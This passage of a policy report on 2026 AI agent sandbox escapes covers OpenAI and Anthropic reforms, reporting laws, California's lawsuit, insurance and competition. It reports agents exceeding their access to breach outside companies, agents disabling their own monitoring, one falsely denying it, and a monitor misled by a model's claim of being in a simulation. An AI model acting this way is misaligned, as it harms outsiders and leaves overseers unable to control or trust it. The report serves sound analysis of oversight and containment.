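| Anthropic's fourth case | January | September | Anthropic |
| Gemini at three companies | May | September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
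| OpenAI agent at Medicare | 19 June | September | The Australian government |

OpenAI disclosed its role fastest in the case where the victim had already raised the alarm. When victims noticed nothing, disclosure took months. Part of the delay came from developers not looking, since Anthropic found three cases within a day once it searched. But OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the Medicare breach before it told anyone in Australia, and technical difficulty can hardly explain that. In all these cases, the developer decided when to look and, unless someone else found out first, when to disclose the incident.

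### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted profitable work, which is more than most software suppliers did after the Morris worm.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks, on its latest models; the largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August | Paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks |
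| Hacking tests | Blocked ExploitGym and restarted other work case by case | Stopped them all, then resumed under new rules |
| Isolation | Virtual machines for high-risk code, with two independent layers of network limits | Stronger isolation for high-risk tests; no internet by default in tests by outside partners |
| Monitoring | Required whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests | A classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person |

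OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. The most serious alerts now page someone at any hour, and if the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff needed a reason to stop the run on 27 June, but under the new rule they would have been expected to pause it, because the alert was real and they could not have shown it to be false. But the rule would have helped only if the system had classed that alert as serious, and in August OpenAI was still working out which behaviour belonged in which class.

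Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new rules for outside testers that address the causes of the company's own incidents. Before every test, testers should check that the sandbox is sealed and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet", rather than as statements about the set-up that may turn out to be false.

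Most of these measures already existed in some form. OpenAI extended monitors it had used on coding agents, and it had been developing many of its new training methods before July. Microsoft's overhaul after Code Red and Nimda also built on existing methods.

Anthropic began some of its reforms in April, before it knew of any break-in, when it made security its main priority. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It had concluded that its new Mythos models would attract skilled attackers and that its own use of agents was growing faster than its defences. But Anthropic admitted that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The work protected the company's models and customer data. The evaluations ran on separate machines with no access to either,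 so an escape there would mostly harm strangers. In the historical cases, too, people acted earliest against losses they would bear themselves.

The changes also apply mostly to models that the laboratories are training and testing. Customers choose how to run their own agents, and in November Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default.

### Whether the changes held

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, an ABC News report from October 2026, described two recent cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

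These cases show a weakness in relying on monitoring. Like a reference monitor, a monitoring system should be protected from the programs it checks, whatever their reasons for interfering. However, OpenAI noticed these cases and published them fairly soon after they happened, which it had not done with the Medicare breach. It had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, but most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), so the total does not measure how well the later reforms work.

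Monitors can also be misled. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught them, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The reasoning contained an argument that the model was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted that argument as true.

Anthropic's newer models behave better in tests. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one simulated hacking task, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In November it tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the new Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

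That is a large improvement in the model's conduct, but not in the strength of its sandbox. The result may also overstate how well the model behaves outside the test. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Even a low rate matters when many agents are running. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 3.1% chance of crossing a limit, about 37 would do so, and in July a single agent started the message board that hundreds of others joined.

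### A warning shot or an ordinary lapse

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls, work together without permission and do harm that no person directed. The incident also fits the definition of a warning shot used earlier. To improve a test score, the agents gained administrator-level access to a company that much of the AI industry depends on. Agents with a more destructive aim, or a person directing them, could have done much more harm with the same access.

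The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's initial announcement was publicity first and an apology second. A company does benefit from news that its models are powerful. But OpenAI also held back its largest training run and published a detailed account of alerts that its own staff had mishandled, which would be an expensive and embarrassing way to get publicity.

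Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the Hugging Face breach was mainly a failure of containment and that the basic rules of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Much of the evidence supports him. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential and let an alert pass, and Irregular left a connection open. Anthropic, despite its new concerns about its models, still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet.

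McKerchar's account explains the Anthropic and Google cases better than the OpenAI case, in which agents found several previously unknown flaws and shared them with hundreds of other agents. OpenAI had tested that sandbox and thought it secure. Basic rules were still the remedy, but the agents made each lapse much more damaging than an ordinary program would have. The two interpretations are compatible, since an ordinary lapse can reveal that agents are unusually dangerous.

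Someone who sees an incident only as a lapse will close the connection and move on, while someone who sees it as a warning will also ask why the models behaved as they did. METR did the latter when it called for independent investigations of the underlying causes of such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Anthropic moved from the first response towards the second between July and September. It also gave METR much broader access than OpenAI had given it, initially for eight weeks, with permission for employees to share confidential information.

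More pessimistically, people may get used to such events. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* complained that sceptics had long dismissed AI risks as requiring "magic", but that companies had then reached the supposedly magical steps by ordinary means. Dillon and Tinsley's findings about near misses give a reason to worry, since by autumn several incidents had ended without lasting harm to anyone.

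This had not happened inside the companies by December. Both developers paused work, spent money and kept testing. The clearest example of normalisation came before the intrusion, when OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing a system and let them continue. But only a few months have passed. The US government's attestation rule for software suppliers lasted less than two years, and a 30-minute rule that often interrupts expensive training for false alarms will face similar pressure.

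None of these incidents fulfilled Willison's forecast of a disaster caused by hijacked coding agents. Nobody hijacked the agents at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the known damage was limited. Most of these cases were already public when he said in late September that the disaster he predicted had not really happened. His more hopeful forecast, that the industry would solve sandboxing in 2026, had not come true either. Codex and Cursor turned sandboxes on by default, but OpenAI could not keep its research agents inside their sandboxes.

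## Outside pressure on AI developers: law, liability, insurance and competition

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily tightened their testing after the summer's break-ins, and they could loosen it again. Governments, courts, insurers and customers could make that harder. By December 2026, lawmakers had mostly required developers to report accidents, while California's attorney general was arguing in court that poor containment violated existing law.

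### What AI laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The law does not require the plan to include a sandbox. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, about 1% of what Microsoft spent on security work in early 2002.

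New York's RAISE Act closely follows the California law but gives developers less time to report. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU has postponed most requirements for high-risk systems but not the duty to report serious incidents.

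| Law | Position in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU rules for the most capable models | In force since August 2025 | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Reporting since August 2026; safeguards from December 2027 or August 2028 | 2 to 15 days |

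These laws might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but the agents injured nobody. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue either way about whether July's agents met that condition. California's clearest trigger for reporting is therefore close to the top of the scale from demonstrations to disasters, and companies can keep many near misses to themselves.

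The EU's code is broader because it asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it is unclear whether it covers a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

None of these AI laws requires a developer to tell the victim. OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the Medicare breach before contacting Australia. A report to an office in California would not have helped Services Australia unless that office had passed it on.

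### Reports designed for human attackers

Pustozerova and colleagues found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. Ordinary security reports assume that an outsider exploited a flaw and that the system's operator was the victim. In July, however, OpenAI's own agents attacked another company.

Pustozerova and colleagues worked with 23 experts to determine what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The report would list the agent's tools and permissions, how independently it was working, what it read from and wrote to memory, and which other agents it interacted with. They focused on agents that had been attacked, but thought the same information could help explain cases like OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

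An agent's memory matters because an attack can unfold slowly. Suppose the invoice agent reads a hidden instruction in January, saves it as a note and acts on it in September. A record of the September request and reply would not show where the instruction came from. The AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, so the January entry might already be gone. The Act also doesn't explicitly require logs to record tool calls or changes to memory.

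Detailed reports are also risky because they may contain private data, and attackers could break into the reporting system to learn about unfixed vulnerabilities.

NIST asked the public in January 2026 how to secure AI agents and announced a programme on agent standards in February. Any standard it produces for agents would be voluntary unless a law or a buyer required it. In January 2026, the federal government stopped requiring its software suppliers to attest that they followed NIST's guidance.

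A comprehensive AI bill was still waiting in Congress in mid-November despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). Companies may support a national law partly because it could replace differing state rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

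### California's case against OpenAI

State attorneys general acted without waiting for new laws. In August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Fifteen states jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, four months after the attack.

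California Attorney General Bonta's central claim is that the attack was foreseeable. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could hack and often behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards for testing, and put them in an environment they could escape. It adds that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's own report, its staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, which supports part of the complaint.

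If OpenAI should have foreseen that its agents would escape and attack someone, it has a weak defense in arguing that nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Similarly, a person who leaves a gate open can be responsible when a dangerous dog gets out and bites someone, even though nobody told the dog to bite.

The suit relies on two broad laws. One prohibits unfair business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI misled the public when it promised secure sandboxes and close monitoring. The other covers public nuisances, meaning activities that endanger or interfere with a whole community.

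Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought nuisance law should not govern the sale of lawful products. Bonta's case may be easier in one respect, because it concerns what OpenAI's own agents did to outsiders during a test rather than what customers did with a product.

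OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Its spokesman pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The reply could help OpenAI if it shows that nobody knew how to prevent such escapes, but a problem known to the whole industry is also easier to foresee. In a 1932 negligence case, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, even though few of its competitors supplied them.

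The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's openness. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to describe every incident. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. The two counts may be based on different definitions, but outsiders cannot check without the details.

The suit could make developers less open. Bonta can use OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered attacks to argue that the company understood the danger, and its account of the missed alert to argue that it was careless. Other developers may decide to write less down. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, because staying silent would then be risky too.

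### What a ruling would change

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct he calls unsafe. The order would bind only OpenAI, but Anthropic and Google are also based in California. If the judge ruled that careless testing can be a public nuisance, both companies would know that they could face similar suits.

The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

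Even a modest chance of paying for outsiders' losses could change a developer's decision. In the earlier example, a defence costs 100, the threat has a 0.3 chance of being real, and a first attack costs the firm 150 and outsiders 450. Let p be the chance that a court makes the firm pay for the outsiders' losses. The expected cost of waiting is then

0.3 × (150 + 450p + 100) = 75 + 135p.

This exceeds 100 once p is above about 0.19, so the firm should buy the defence now if it sees at least a roughly one-in-five chance of having to pay. The example assumes that the firm has the money and that a court can trace the damage to its agents, neither of which is certain in a disaster.

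In another case, filed in November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which also develops AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several smaller incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to Philadelphia's police, and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The groups want a court order rather than money.

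The private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property, which this law does not require of the attorney general. Their broad argument could also be harder to turn into a workable order. A judge can tell a company to seal its test environments, but the plaintiffs allege that developers have no reliable way to control their models at all.

OpenAI also faces eight state lawsuits and five private ones that arrived in a single week in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The state suits mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children, so OpenAI could win or settle them without containing its agents better.

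### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

A business that uses agents may hope its insurer will pay for their mistakes. Most cyber insurance policies cover a particular security event, such as an intruder stealing data. Agents can cause losses without one. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, according to Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*

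Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of an agent that a company allows onto its network to repair flaws. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the network and exposes private data. This closely resembles a hack, but no outsider attacked the company and the agent had permission to be on the network.

Insurers could encourage containment by charging less for agents that run in sandboxes, or by refusing to cover those that don't. Insurers did something similar after ransomware losses rose around 2020, when many began to require customers to protect logins with a second check, such as a code sent to a phone. But by then they had many claims to learn from, and they have few involving agents. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, told the same journalists that AI companies themselves were still discovering which controls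 they needed.

Insurance can weaken the case for containment when insurers can't tell how well agents are contained. Suppose a sandboxed agent causes expected losses of $20,000 a year and an unsandboxed agent causes $60,000. An insurer that covers equal numbers of each and can't tell them apart has to charge about $40,000 for either. The careful customer then pays twice its expected loss and subsidizes the careless one. This is the market for lemons that Anderson described, with the insurer as the buyer who cannot see quality.

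Insurers and their advisers disagree about where the market is going. In August, Claims Journal reported that most insurers were clarifying how existing policies applied to AI rather than excluding it. QBE, for example, said it would still cover an ordinary cyber incident that AI had made worse. But some executives were discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many companies, and for costly decisions by agents that work as designed.

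By November, Erin Kenneally was arguing that insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were adding it, and that many companies had lost cover without knowing (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She has a commercial interest because her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks. The insurer AXA XL described four kinds of AI loss that would involve different policies but did not say which policy would pay for each (Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*).

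An insurance exclusion might encourage containment more than generous cover would, because a customer who bears the loss has a reason to prevent it. But this works only if the customer has read the policy.

### Losses too large to insure

Anthropic addressed the same problem in its 26 October filing to sell shares to the public. The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The company warned that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also expects large and unpredictable legal claims if its agents do harm while working for users (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*).

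Anthropic would have to cover some losses by contract. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, noted that the company has given unlimited indemnities, or promises to cover other parties' losses, and that its insurance did not cover the full cost of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both give Anthropic strong reasons to prevent accidents that would lead to claims.

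A catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover, according to the filing. The worldwide market for cyber insurance was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. The WannaCry attack of 2017 did about $8 billion of damage, according to an estimate cited by Chatham House, so a few attacks of that size in one year could exhaust the premiums if policies covered all the damage. If the developer went bankrupt, its victims would bear the remaining losses.

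The nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the worst possible accident. In 1957, before any serious accident at an American commercial reactor, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which combined private insurance with a government guarantee and limited the industry's liability. But the law also reduced how much the industry itself would lose in a disaster, and in the historical cases the prospect of such a loss was the best predictor of early reform. Unless a similar law for AI required containment in return for the guarantee, it could weaken one of the strongest reasons for developers to take care.

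### The cost of slowing down alone

Competition works against all these pressures. Anthropic told investors that more safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead might not last, because Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand its AI business. That sum is more than 500 times the cost of the open-source security plan that followed Log4Shell.

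Releases follow each other quickly. Within four months of disclosing what Mythos 5 had done in its tests, Anthropic had tested two successors, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A company that slows down alone loses time to its rivals, but the whole industry benefits if the delay prevents an accident that would have damaged trust in it.

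Developers could avoid that disadvantage by slowing down together, but US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay new models would leave customers with fewer choices, and a safety motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

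Supporters of coordination can reply that courts often allow competitors to agree on technical standards when the benefits to customers outweigh the harm to competition. An agreement to test every sandbox before using it would be much easier to defend than an agreement to release nothing for six months. Antitrust law can also protect safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

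To limit antitrust risk, companies can lobby together for a law that would bind all of them, which is generally legal even if the law would reduce competition. Congress can also grant a limited antitrust exception, as it did when it let competitors share information about Y2K repairs.

Rivalry with China creates a similar problem between countries. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and American opponents of a slowdown argue that China would use the time to catch up. An agreement between the two governments would answer this objection, but each would need to trust the other to keep it or be able to check that it did.

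These objections apply far more to slowing AI development than to containing agents. A developer can disconnect a test from the internet without a treaty, an antitrust exemption or its rivals' consent, and doing so does not give China a better model. Containment still takes engineers' time and may delay a release by days or weeks.

### A few developers and many users

AI developers may be able to reform faster than earlier software makers did. Log4j was in thousands of companies' products, while the non-profits' suit names only five companies as developers of frontier AI. Each company's leaders can give orders to their own staff, as Gates did at Microsoft. OpenAI had paused training on its latest models within about five weeks of announcing its role in the Hugging Face attack, whereas Gates's memo came six months after Code Red.

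Business customers also put pressure on AI developers. Anthropic gets much of its revenue from a few customers and told investors that losing even one large customer could hurt it, as Ortutay reported. It also advertises its attention to safety when selling to businesses. Microsoft reformed when the worms gave its customers a reason to leave. A customer that buys AI through a contract can leave more easily than a company that runs its whole office on Windows.

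This argument works best for features that customers can see. A bank can ask whether a coding agent runs in a sandbox, and choose Codex or Cursor over Claude Code if it wants sandboxing by default. It can't easily inspect how a developer tests unreleased models, and most of 2026's known break-ins began during such tests. Those break-ins also harmed outsiders rather than customers, so customers had less reason to complain.

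Although there are only a few developers, millions of users decide what their AI agents are allowed to access, and many Claude Code users switch off most of its checks. A developer can change the default for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with auto mode, but users who find a restriction inconvenient may turn it off or move to a competitor.

### Laws that take years and models that take months

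In September, Ortutay reported, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that in six months to a year an AI system might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet. That would be between March and September 2027. Amodei could be wrong, and he leads a company that presents itself as the responsible choice, but he has access to models that the public has not seen.

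New York's reporting law would take effect before that period. The EU's postponed safeguards for high-risk systems would start after it, in December 2027 at the earliest. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and more than four years later its rule still wasn't final. If a new rule for agents took as long, it would arrive in about 2031.

Lawsuits can be slower still. Santa Clara County filed the California lead paint case in 2000, and the companies settled in 2019. Bonta could ask for a preliminary order much sooner, but he would have to persuade a judge that the danger could not wait for a trial. OpenAI might also settle within months and agree to changes.

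Governments can issue rules quickly in a crisis if they have prepared beforehand. The Transportation Security Administration issued its first pipeline directive within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, using powers it already had. Chatham House found the same pattern in other fields, where crises sped up the use of existing institutions but rarely created new ones. For AI agents, the most useful preparation would be to give a regulator the power to inspect test environments and suspend unsafe ones. Otherwise, the regulator would have to ask Congress for that power after agents had escaped.
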